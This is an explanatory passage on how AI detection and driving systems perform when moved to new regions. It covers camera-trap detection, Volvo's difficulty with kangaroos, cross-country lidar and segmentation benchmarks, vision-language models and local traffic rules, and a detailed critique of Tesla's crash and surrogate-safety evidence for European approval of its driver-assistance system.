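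*Multi-Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use* describes another survey that divided the work this way. The survey team collected 1,726,954 photos, and MegaDetector cut the number that volunteers had to label to 186,861, about 12% of which turned out to be empty. The team checked the volunteers' labels against an expert's and found them accurate, but the check covered only photos MegaDetector had kept, so it could not reveal animals in the photos MegaDetector had discarded.

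MegaDetector gives each detection a confidence score, and the number of animals it discards depends partly on the minimum score users set for keeping a photo. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* that a high threshold discards some photos of animals, while a low one leaves people with more empty photos to sort.

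Some animals are hard for MegaDetector to find at any confidence threshold. *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats*, a survey in the Republic of Congo, compared MegaDetector with a manual review of six months of photos. MegaDetector made false detections in only 2.3% of the photos and found every kind of animal except insects and bats. Alsini describes a survey of snakes in the Florida Everglades in which MegaDetector removed 94.5% of the empty photos but found 17.1% of the photos with snakes, compared with 96.2% for human reviewers. In a survey of birds on two freshwater lakes, it found about half of the birds at a low threshold, and 97.5% of its detections were false. The researchers in the lake survey went back to screening every photo by hand.

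## Driving perception moved between countries

Missing an animal is more dangerous in driving than in a camera-trap survey, because the car may hit it. Carmakers usually develop their detection systems around the roads, vehicles and animals of a few places, then sell the cars in many others.

### Volvo and the kangaroos

In 2015, Volvo engineers went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos at the roadside. Volvo Cars said its earlier research in Sweden had covered moose, reindeer and cows, and that it needed to calibrate its technology on real kangaroos because they are smaller and move more erratically. The system under development used a radar in the grille and a camera in the windscreen, and would brake if a collision was imminent.

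In June 2017, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC News that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer". He also said that Volvo's system first had to learn to recognise a kangaroo, whose shape changes when it sits, stands or moves. According to the article, the distance error occurs because the cars use the ground as a reference point, but this explanation is in the reporter's words, not Pickett's.

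Simple geometry shows how a ground reference could cause the error. This is an illustration, not Volvo's algorithm. Suppose a camera at height h above a flat road sees an animal's feet at distance d. The line of sight drops by h over that distance, so a system that assumes the feet are on the road can work out d from the slope. If the feet are actually at height z, the line of sight drops by only h − z, and the system gets

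distance reading = d × h / (h − z)

If the camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 30 m away has its feet 0.5 m up in mid-hop, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 m. The estimate returns to 30 m when the kangaroo lands. A walking moose always has a hoof on the road, so its estimated distance is correct and tests on moose alone would not reveal the error.

In this example, the camera overestimates distance by 56% at any range, which is more dangerous than an underestimate because it delays braking. A car at 100 km/h reaches an animal 30 m ahead in about 1.1 seconds. A hop that lifts the feet half a metre lasts about 0.6 seconds, so the distance could be wrong for more than half the time left to react. Radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, regardless of where the feet are, so the camera's geometry may not fully explain what Volvo saw.

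Press reports presented the problem as one with self-driving cars. BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* does so in its title, but its text identifies the system as Large Animal Detection on the 2017 S90 and XC90, which people drove themselves. SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes Kevin McCann, Volvo Australia's managing director, as saying that "a driverless car does not yet exist" and that the company would solve the problem by 2020. Gilboy, in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, added that the weakness had gone unnoticed with moose because they stay level with the road. This explanation fits the geometry above, but Gilboy did not attribute it to Volvo.

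It is unclear whether Volvo met its 2020 date. Its EX90, which reached Australia in 2024, had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and would not need the ground as a reference. Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* reports that Volvo has dropped lidar for 2026. Volkswagen is still testing RooBadge, a device that uses sound to keep kangaroos off the road, according to Good Good Good's *Kangaroos cause 90% of wildlife crashes in Australia*. The Indian carmaker Mahindra has a system that detects cattle, but CARS24's *Mahindra’s ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?* warns that it would need extensive testing in Australian conditions.

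Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* reports that one of its insurers, AAMI, received more than 24,000 claims for wildlife collisions in 2025, and that kangaroos accounted for more than 80% of collisions. Researchers in Queensland have tried detecting animals from the roadside instead of the car. Their paper on cassowaries, *Endangered Alert* (2024), lists collecting and labelling enough data as a challenge, which is also a challenge for the rarer species in camera-trap surveys.

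### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

Cars differ between countries too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied detectors that take lidar measurements and draw a three-dimensional box around each car. They trained the same detector separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five:

- **KITTI:** in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day and in clear weather
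- **Argoverse:** Miami and Pittsburgh
- **nuScenes:** Boston and Singapore
- **Lyft:** Palo Alto, California
- **Waymo:** Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco

A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share more than 70% of the volume they cover together. Average precision combines the fraction of cars the detector finds with the fraction of its boxes that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

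On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 and the one trained on KITTI, a German dataset, scored 11.9. On KITTI, the KITTI-trained detector scored 82.5 and the Waymo-trained one scored 13.1. The paper's text puts some of these results under moderate difficulty, but its table lists them as easy. At moderate difficulty on Waymo, the Waymo-trained detector scored 67.9 and the KITTI-trained one scored 12.3.

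The German-trained detector scored only 11.9 mostly because it drew boxes of the wrong size around American cars, not because it failed to find them. When the researchers relaxed the overlap requirement to below 40%, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on the German data as the one trained there. Small size errors can fail the strict threshold because they multiply across three dimensions. A perfectly placed box that is 12% too small in length, width and height fills only 0.88³, or 68%, of the true box and counts as a miss. Seen from above, with height ignored, the same box fills 77% and counts as correct. On this overhead measure, the German-trained detector scored 45.2 on Waymo.

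KITTI had the smallest cars of the five datasets and Waymo the largest. The researchers note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about 5 m long, while Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 m. A lidar measures only the side of a car that faces it, so the detector must estimate the rest based on the cars it was trained on.

One experiment measured the effect of size alone by resizing the box of every car the detector had roughly located to the car's true dimensions, without moving the box. The German-trained detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, closing almost nine tenths of the gap with the locally trained detector. This is an upper limit on the gain from correcting size, since the true size of each vehicle isn't available on the road.

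The practical correction needs only the average size of local cars, which could come from sales or registration records. The researchers stretched the German cars in the training data, along with the lidar points on them, by the difference between the German and local averages, then continued training on the result. They also tried continuing to train the original detector with ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table shows the German-trained detector's scores on easy cases.

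| Tested on | No correction | Average size corrected | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

On Waymo, the size correction recovered 41.4 points, or 56% of the gap. Using ten labelled scenes recovered 80% of the gap. A simpler method, which added the size difference to each finished box without retraining, reached only 16.2 points. It overcorrects because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the cars it sees.

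Some of the loss is unrelated to the country. Detectors trained on Argoverse and Lyft, both entirely American, scored 40.2 and 64.7 on Waymo, about 45 and 21 points below the local detector. The five datasets use different lidars, and Waymo has about ten times as many laser points on each car as nuScenes. Moving from Germany lowered the score by 73 points, so car size and other local differences probably added a good deal to the loss that any change of dataset would cause. Testing the same sensors in both countries would separate the two effects.

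### Indian roads and European labels

Differences in average car size are easy to correct because a detector trained in Germany can already recognize cars. But European label sets had no category for some common sights on Indian roads. For *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) collected 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad and labelled every pixel. They compared the result with Cityscapes, a standard collection of about 5,000 street scenes, most of them from German cities.

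The Indian dataset added labels for auto-rickshaws, animals, billboards and kerbs. It also split flat ground into three kinds. "Road" is safe to drive on, "drivable fallback" is ground such as a muddy verge that a car could use but perhaps not safely, and "non-drivable fallback" is ground it should avoid. In Cityscapes, a pavement or barrier usually marks the edge of the road. On Indian roads, dirt can cover the edge, and models trained on Cityscapes often labelled the flat ground beyond it as road.

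Familiar categories also looked different. The pictures show motorcycles with several riders, more worn vehicles, pedestrians who cross anywhere and, in one case, a herd of buffalo on the road at dusk.

The researchers trained the same kind of model on each dataset and tested each model on both. For each of 16 labels, they divided the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators gave that label by the number that either gave it, then averaged the results. A perfect model would score 100.

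| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on Indian roads |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76 | 34 |
| Indian roads | 49 | 70 |

Comparing the two models on the same pictures best measures how much unfamiliar training data hurts performance. The gap was 36 points on Indian roads and 27 on Cityscapes. The Indian-trained model transferred better, which may be partly because it had about twice as many training pictures, though the researchers also found more variety within most categories in the Indian data.

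Recognition of large, uniform things transferred best. In India, the European-trained model scored 76 on vegetation and 72 on road, but 30 on people, 19 on buses, 10 on bicycles and 8 on traffic lights. In Europe, it had scored 81 on people and 67 on traffic lights.

The comparison used only labels that all the datasets shared, so these scores leave out the new labels. A model with no label for an auto-rickshaw has to label it as something else, and the test mostly doesn't count that mistake. The European-trained model's score of 34 therefore excludes some of the things it was least prepared for.

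A model trained on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage, scored 32 on the Indian pictures. It got exactly zero on five labels, including pavements, traffic signs and traffic lights. These zeros seem more likely to come from a mismatch in how the two datasets code their labels than from a complete failure to recognise things like traffic signs. Without those five labels, the model's score would be 46.

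Even the model trained on Indian data scored below 25 on bicycles, traffic lights and fences when the researchers tested it on the fuller set of labels. The dataset also has few pixels of animals and covers only two southern cities and their surroundings. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Hafez and colleagues, 2022) later added 12,000 labelled lidar frames from Indian roads, so that developers could also train and test three-dimensional detectors on Indian data.

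Coverage can be just as uneven within a single city. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool for finding skews in image datasets and applied it to the New York part of BDD100K, which volunteers filmed wherever they happened to drive. When the researchers sorted the city's postcodes into ten groups by average income, the two richest groups had far more pictures per square mile than the other eight. Richer areas might have more roads, so the researchers also counted pictures per resident, and a large difference remained. Some of that may reflect business districts, where many people drive but few live.

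Pictures from richer postcodes were also more likely to include bicycles and pedestrians. A model tested on this footage would therefore get a score that depends mostly on wealthier streets, which have a different mix of road users from poorer ones. The researchers did not test a model by neighbourhood, so the size of any gap in accuracy is unknown. They also found snow in 10% of the New York pictures and 0.3% of those from northern California.

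### Planning a route in an unfamiliar city

Newer driving models detect objects and also plan the car's path. Researchers often test whether the planning transfers between countries by training a model in Boston, where people drive on the right, and running it in Singapore, where they drive on the left.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested SparseDrive, a model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path, on recordings from Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the planned path was on average 0.61 m from the one the human driver took. In three districts of Singapore, the average was between 1.06 and 1.32 m. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01% in Boston to 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. This share varied fivefold between districts of the same city, so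 results from one district may not hold for the whole country.

The paper's own method, which adjusts the model while it drives and uses no labelled local data, recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy. Training on labelled local recordings appears to do more. In *RoCA* (2025), the same model had an error of 0.544 m in Singapore after ordinary retraining there, and 0.492 m with *RoCA*'s improved method. The two papers may not have measured error in the same way, so the comparison is rough.

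Both experiments replay recorded drives, so the model's plans don't affect what happens next. They also count a safe path as an error if it differs from the human driver's. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) instead used a simulator that responds to the model's choices. Each test lasts nine seconds, and the model succeeds if it reaches a target point. A model trained on human driving in Boston succeeded in 42% of the Singapore tests.

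To improve the model's driving in Singapore, the researchers built simulated traffic from the city's lane maps, speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the model drove all the cars. They earned rewards for reaching their targets and penalties for crashing, leaving the road or straying too far from the human style learned in Boston. The success rate rose above 90% without training on any recordings of Singaporean drivers. The driving also became more like that of real Singaporean drivers, rising from 0.679 to about 0.765 on a standard measure of realism.

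This model receives the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles directly rather than from camera images. Its failures in Singapore therefore came from not knowing how to drive there, and the 90% does not include any errors a camera would add. The gain also probably includes some general benefit from practising the task the test scored.

Other work tries to prepare models for new places before deployment. *CityGen* (2026) generates training images in the style of the target city from detailed maps of it, and reports better detection, segmentation and planning in unseen cities. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) trained models on up to 263,000 scenarios from American and Singaporean cities and tested them on other American cities. Adding more varied places helped more than adding more data, much as the camera-trap classifier gained little from more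 photos at the same sites. All of these results come from recorded or simulated driving, so they are weaker evidence about deployment than results from public roads, such as those Tesla has offered for its driving assistant in Europe or those from the recent road tests in Australia.

### Vision-language models and local traffic rules

Some developers now build driving systems on vision-language models, which are trained on images and text from much of the world. This training could help the systems cope with a new country. Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that the models can usually describe a foreign street but often choose the wrong action for it.

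*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) describes a dataset of 3,847 hours of driving video from 63 countries and regions. A small model trained on 200,000 Chinese examples was tested on Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and a group of other countries. It described scenes about as well as a version trained on the worldwide mix, but it chose the right driving command only 11.7% to 12.8% of the time, against 29.5% for the worldwide version. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 22.4%.

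The overall score does not show this. The China-trained model scored between 67.2 and 70.3 overall, compared with 65.4 for the worldwide version, because it predicted the car's path over the next few seconds more accurately. The paper's claim that planning suffered most from the move is true only of some planning measures, including the choice of command. The China-trained model's combined planning score was higher than the worldwide version's in all four regions. The tests for the two versions also differed, and the paper gives no score for the China-trained model on Chinese roads, so the results can't show exactly how much its performance dropped outside China.

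*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested knowledge of local rules more directly. Turning right at a red light, for example, is often legal in the United States but generally prohibited in Japan. The benchmark has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States, and the questions don't name the country. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, answered correctly. In the last column, the prompt included the relevant Japanese rule.

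| Type of question | United States | Britain | India | Japan | Japan, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the scene | 97.0 | 85.0 | 90.2 | 16.4 | 82.4 |
| What will happen next | 66.7 | 54.0 | 67.6 | 45.2 | 80.0 |
| What the car should do | 67.0 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| Other local rules | 47.1 | 30.0 | 48.1 | 26.7 | 41.9 |

The 16.4% accuracy is lower than random guessing among four options would give, which suggests that the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, a shape that means "give way" in most countries. Accuracy improved greatly when the model was given a sentence about the rule, which shows that it could detect the sign but lacked the information about what it meant. When Ma and colleagues sorted a sample of another model's errors by hand, they attributed 84% of the errors on Japanese scenes to missing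 knowledge of local rules.

The model did worse in Japan than in the United States on some questions but better on what the car should do, perhaps because a cautious answer is often right. With the pictures removed, three models still answered 46% to 49% of all the questions correctly. Supplying the rule did not always help, and it lowered Qwen's score on what the car should do in India from 76.2% to 53.6%.

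Local rules matter less often in everyday driving than in these questions. The researchers discarded most of their initial 17,000 or so questions, partly because they kept only those that depend on a particular country's rules. They tested only open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest commercial models would do.

A car could carry a rulebook for each country, but it would need to apply the right one. The models did noticeably worse when the prompt contained another country's rule, and giving them the rules for all six countries did not reliably work better than giving them only the relevant one. Ma and colleagues therefore trained models to give the same answers without the rule in the prompt as they would have given with it. Without a rule in the prompt, Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and its score for identifying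 what is in Japanese scenes rose to 97.2%. The training covered the same six countries as the test, so the results do not show how the model would do in other countries.

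## Tesla's evidence for bringing its driving assistant to Europe

Tesla's driving assistant has been on public roads for years, mostly in North America, and the company has published a detailed case for letting European customers use it. All the crashes Tesla counts for the system happened in North America, so European regulators have had to decide how far this record applies to their own roads.

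### The system and its route to approval

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, the web page presenting the evidence, describes a neural network that receives images from eight cameras and imitates good human driving. FSD can change lanes, leave a motorway and handle junctions and roundabouts. A cabin camera watches the driver, and the car slows to a stop if the driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention. In autumn 2026, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving to satisfy European regulators.

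In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check afterwards. The EU requires type approval, meaning a national authority must approve a vehicle or component before it goes on the road. Tesla's FSD does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, so it needs an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. To qualify, it must offer an equivalent level of safety.

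Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on motorways and on other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel. The others would let it start manoeuvres while the driver is getting attention warnings, corner harder than the regulation allows, and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that twelve countries had recognised the approval by 2 December, most recently Italy.

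EU-wide approval requires a committee vote in which at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) reports that the committee discussed FSD on 5 May without voting. A second meeting also ended without a vote. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December. As of 5 December, the countries had not voted.

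If the committee rejects FSD, the national approvals will lapse, after six months according to Jakobi. If it approves FSD, the European Commission must start adapting the general rules, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. The vote could therefore affect what other carmakers may sell, and the committee meets in private.

### Crash rates on two continents

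Tesla's crash rates for FSD come from nearly 2 billion miles that its North American customers drove with the system between January and October 2025. Tesla classes a collision as major if an airbag or similar device deploys. It counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over.

The main baseline is manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The table gives major collisions per million miles on four kinds of road. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, and collectors are the busier streets within towns.

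| Road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

On highways, FSD's rate is 45% below that of manually driven Teslas in North America (1 − 0.118/0.213), but the same as the European manual rate. On local roads, FSD's rate is 40% below the North American manual rate and 4% below the European one. The 4% difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, because its 95% interval runs from 28% lower to 29% higher.

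On the other two kinds of road, FSD has fewer major collisions than European drivers, 43% fewer on arterials and 16% fewer on collectors. Its rate of minor collisions, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h but no airbag deploys, is 13% to 29% below the European manual rate on all four kinds of road.

Over all roads together, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles, 30% fewer than the 0.285 for European manual drivers. This comparison overstates FSD's advantage because 63% of its miles were on highways, compared with 45% of European manual miles, and highways have the fewest collisions per mile. If FSD's miles were split among the four kinds of road in European proportions, its rate would be 0.245, which is 14% below that of European manual drivers, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. With the same adjustment, FSD's rate would be about 50% below that of North American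 manual drivers.

Neither baseline gives FSD's crash rate in Europe. Tesla argues that the European comparison is a hard test because FSD was driving on American roads, which are less safe than European ones. Other drivers surely caused some of FSD's collisions, and those should be rarer in Europe. If FSD cut highway collisions in Europe by the same 45%, its rate would be about 0.065 per million miles. But a system that learned mostly from American driving could make more mistakes on European roads. North American figures cannot show which effect is larger.

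Tesla also overstates the comparison in its summary of the collision study, where it says that FSD beats European manual driving on every kind of road. Its own table shows FSD doing marginally worse on highways, and a later note correctly counts seven wins out of eight.

Tesla itself lists several limits of this evidence. The crash comparison separates the four kinds of road but does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and if they prefer easy conditions, its crash rate will look better than it should. Tesla therefore describes the results as "observational associations" rather than estimates of what FSD causes. The figures also measure FSD together with the person supervising it, so they provide little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

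The American and European systems also differ. When RDW announced the approval, it wrote that cars in the two regions use different software versions and that the US version is "NOT comparable" to the EU one. If so, the nearly 2 billion miles driven in America are weaker evidence for Europe than they would be if the software were the same, even before considering differences in the roads.

### A million miles in Europe

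Tesla's own staff have driven FSD for 993,940 miles in Europe, and the company reports no major or minor collision due to the system. To see how much that record proves, one can work out how many major collisions European Tesla owners would have had over the same miles, at their manual rates:

expected collisions = 0.55 × 0.117 + 0.15 × 0.252 + 0.24 × 0.454 + 0.06 × 0.619 ≈ 0.25

The first number in each pair is the distance driven with FSD, in millions of miles, on highways, arterials, collectors and local roads. When ordinary drivers would be expected to have 0.25 collisions, their chance of having none is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. They would usually have had no collisions either, and a system with twice their collision rate would have had none about 61% of the time.

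To show with 95% confidence that its system's major collision rate is no worse than that of manual driving, Tesla would need about 12 million miles without a major collision. At the manual rate of 0.25 per million miles, about three major collisions would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 5% (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

Minor collisions are more common, so their absence is more informative. European owners would have had about 0.8 minor collisions over this distance, which brings the expected total to just over one. At the owners' rate, there would be about a 35% chance of no collisions of either kind. The absence of collisions makes it unlikely that FSD, with a trained driver, has more than about three times the owners' overall collision rate, but it can't show that the rate is lower.

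Tesla's staff also drove 1.95 million European miles by hand to collect training data, and Tesla lists no collisions in those miles either. At the owners' collision rates, one would expect more than two. This suggests that Tesla's trained drivers crash less than ordinary owners, so the absence of collisions with FSD may be due as much to the drivers as to the software.

The page's overview gives the European distance as "over 793K" miles in eight countries, while the detailed study gives 993,940. The mileages listed for those eight countries add up to 811,888, so the overview's figure is probably an earlier total that Tesla did not update. Using 793,000 miles would raise the chance of no major collisions from 78% to 82%, which does not change the conclusion.

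Where the miles came from matters more:

| Country | Miles with FSD |
|---|---|
| Germany | 193,805 |
| Spain | 166,936 |
| Netherlands | 157,723 |
| France | 89,444 |
| Italy | 69,586 |
| United Kingdom | 50,001 |
| Switzerland | 44,329 |
| Finland | 40,064 |

Germany, Spain and the Netherlands supplied just over half of the total mileage. Another 182,052 miles came from countries that Tesla doesn't break down, since it lists only those with the most mileage. The list has no country in the Balkans or the Baltics, and Finland is the only Nordic one. Tesla says it made sure to include the largest and most populous European countries, but its list omits Poland, the EU's fifth most populous member, as well as Romania, Greece, Portugal, Ireland and Sweden.

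Several of the countries that accepted FSD first had little or no listed mileage. None of the four countries that had recognised the Dutch approval by 12 June is among the eight. According to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026), the Flemish mobility minister asked for no more than 5,000 km of testing with one car, even though Flanders' roads, lined with houses and shops, are very different from Dutch ones.

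### Emergency braking and other substitutes for crashes

Tesla had too few European miles to compare crash rates, so it used surrogate measures, which are events that happen more often than crashes and may indicate danger. It counted automatic emergency braking, hard acceleration and braking, hard cornering, horn use and indicator use. On most of these measures, its driving assistant, FSD, did much better than European owners driving by hand. Hard braking, for example, was 69% less frequent with FSD off the highway and 86% less frequent on it.

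Automatic emergency braking is probably the most useful of these measures because the car brakes by itself only when a crash seems imminent. The table gives the number of activations per million miles.

| Road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | FSD, Europe | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30.9 | 118.6 | 7.6 | 112.6 |
| Arterial | 34.4 | 176.0 | 6.7 | 303.8 |
| Urban collector | 44.1 | 231.2 | 119.3 | 454.4 |
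| Local | 55.9 | 343.8 | 682.7 | 653.6 |

On North American local roads, FSD triggered emergency braking 84% less often than manual drivers. On European local roads, its rate was slightly higher than manual drivers' and about twelve times its North American rate. Manual drivers' rate was also higher in Europe, but only about twice as high, so a general difference between the roads explains only part of FSD's increase. Local roads, which include residential streets and driveways, made up about 6% of the European miles but accounted for 37 of the 69 activations.

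Tesla mentions this exception and attributes it to the short distance, about 54,000 miles, and to the several software versions in the data. The events did cluster, with daily counts about six times as variable as they would be if the events were independent. Roughly adjusting for this gives a rate between about 130 and 1,200 per million miles. Even the low end of that range is more than double FSD's North American rate.

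Differences between the drivers may explain part of the gap. Tesla trained its European staff to intervene as little as possible, while an American customer would probably brake before the car had to. Whatever the cause, the North American result held up worst on European local roads, which Tesla's overview leaves out. The overview says emergency braking was 77% to 97% rarer in Europe, but that range also leaves out urban collectors, where the detailed results show a reduction of only 70%.

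The other measures have problems too. Tesla acknowledges that only the driver can sound the horn, so fewer honks may just mean that the staff driving were calmer. The data on horns, indicators, acceleration and cornering cover about 249,000 miles in Europe, all driven between 2 June and 9 September 2025. Nordic regulators asked about winter safety at the May meeting, but these data include no winter driving.

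For its evidence on speeding, Tesla took 708 random samples in which FSD was exceeding the speed limit it had detected, left out the slowest, and compared the car's speed with that of the vehicles around it. In 98% of the remaining 680 samples, FSD was no faster than the median of those vehicles. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of reckless driving, but it does not address the complaint from regulators that the car broke the limit at all.

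### Repeated routes in six cities

Tesla also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. It chose routes with many difficult places, such as roundabouts, tram lines and busy cycle paths. The routes were held out of FSD's training data, though the system had trained on other European driving. Each encounter with a junction, crossing, traffic light or similar feature counts as a test, and FSD passes if the safety driver does not have to intervene.

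FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. The percentage is high partly because each route contains hundreds of tests, most of them easy. FSD failed about 2,270 tests in 611 runs, or nearly four per run. The runs covered roughly 22,900 km, so the driver had to step in for a failed test about once every 10 km. The driver may have stepped in less often than that, because one mistake at a junction with a traffic light could fail two tests.

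FSD's lowest pass rates were about 93% for obeying stop signs and for keeping out of bus lanes, and 94% for highway exits. Tesla divides its daytime results into six unnamed groups, which appear to be the six cities, and the failures were concentrated in a few of them. In one group, FSD failed 26 of 113 highway exits, while in the other five it failed none. In another, it failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, compared with three of 556 in total in the other three groups that had bus lanes.

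Tesla's confidence intervals for these pass rates treat every test as independent, but FSD encountered the same junctions up to 184 times. As with camera traps, the results are therefore much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a new town. Copenhagen had only 32 runs, totalling about 880 km. Tesla says the routes are meant to stress the system and are not statistically representative.

### The Dutch regulator's own tests

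RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* followed questions in the Dutch parliament in June 2026. RDW assessed FSD for more than 18 months. Its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs with their own equipment. The testing took more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD and checked how Tesla had collected its figures, and its own data experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

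RDW used a better baseline than the American comparisons did. It compared FSD test cars in Europe with the latest Teslas without FSD that meet European safety rules, which avoids differences in roads and car age. But 1.8 million km is only about 1.1 million miles, so this comparison, like Tesla's, could not have settled the crash rate. RDW's conclusion must therefore depend mostly on its own test runs and on surrogate measures. It has not published the detailed results, and it says commercial confidentiality limits what it can share.

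RDW's claim about safety is also more modest than Tesla's. When it announced the approval, RDW wrote that FSD was "safer than other driver assistance systems" because FSD monitors the driver so strictly. By June, it was describing FSD as "at least as safe as" those systems. Both times RDW compared FSD with rival assistants, and it did not claim that FSD crashes less than an unaided driver. That may be enough for Article 39, which requires equivalent safety, but it does not support the large reductions in crashes that Tesla advertises.

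RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. These reports should in time cover a large number of European miles by ordinary drivers, which the test fleet could not provide. The first Dutch crash figures since approval and independent road tests in Belgium and Australia already give some idea of how FSD performs outside North America.

### Reuters' findings and the replies

Reuters published two sets of criticisms about different material. The first, in June, was about slides that Tesla had shown to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. In the slides, Tesla said that cars with FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could save 32,000 lives a year. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted called this misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news.

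The researchers found that the comparison used two definitions of a crash. For FSD, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, while the national figure included every crash in which a vehicle needed a tow truck, and many of those are minor. The average Tesla on American roads was also 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars have safety equipment unrelated to FSD. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, compared it to saying "My jet airplane is faster than your World War II bomber".

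Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that the researchers also objected to Tesla's assumption that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States. The objection applies more naturally to the estimate of lives saved than to the distance between crashes.

Tesla's evidence page avoids the worst of these problems by using the same definition of a major collision for every group and comparing FSD mainly with Teslas that have modern safety features. But it also uses older Teslas without those features to represent the average car, and its largest claimed reductions, of 71% to 90%, come from that comparison.

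Regulators in Sweden, Germany and France objected that Tesla's data reflected American roads, traffic and laws. newmobility.news also reports that Dutch tests found Full Self-Driving unreliable at detecting motorcyclists.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) carries the second Reuters investigation, from October, in which seven traffic-safety researchers examined the evidence in Tesla's European case. They agreed that Tesla had far too few European miles with FSD to compare crash rates, which fits the calculation above. They considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger and hard braking a better one, though its link to crash rates is not well established either. All seven said the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla's tables could not show this, because they count everything from a deployed airbag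 to a death as a major collision.

The researchers also questioned Tesla's use of professional drivers, who know the system better than customers do. Tesla's answer covers one measure, whether drivers check their mirrors and windows before a lane change. It says that ride-along drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave results consistent with those of its staff, and it submitted these results to regulators in a separate document. Tesla also has a much larger set of 513 million lane changes by ordinary customers, but these were made with the North American version of the driver monitoring system.

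Reuters also obtained emails between Tesla and several European regulators. They show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting its terms and methods. Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles said that the friendly tone of RDW's replies raised doubts about its impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is routine. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions.

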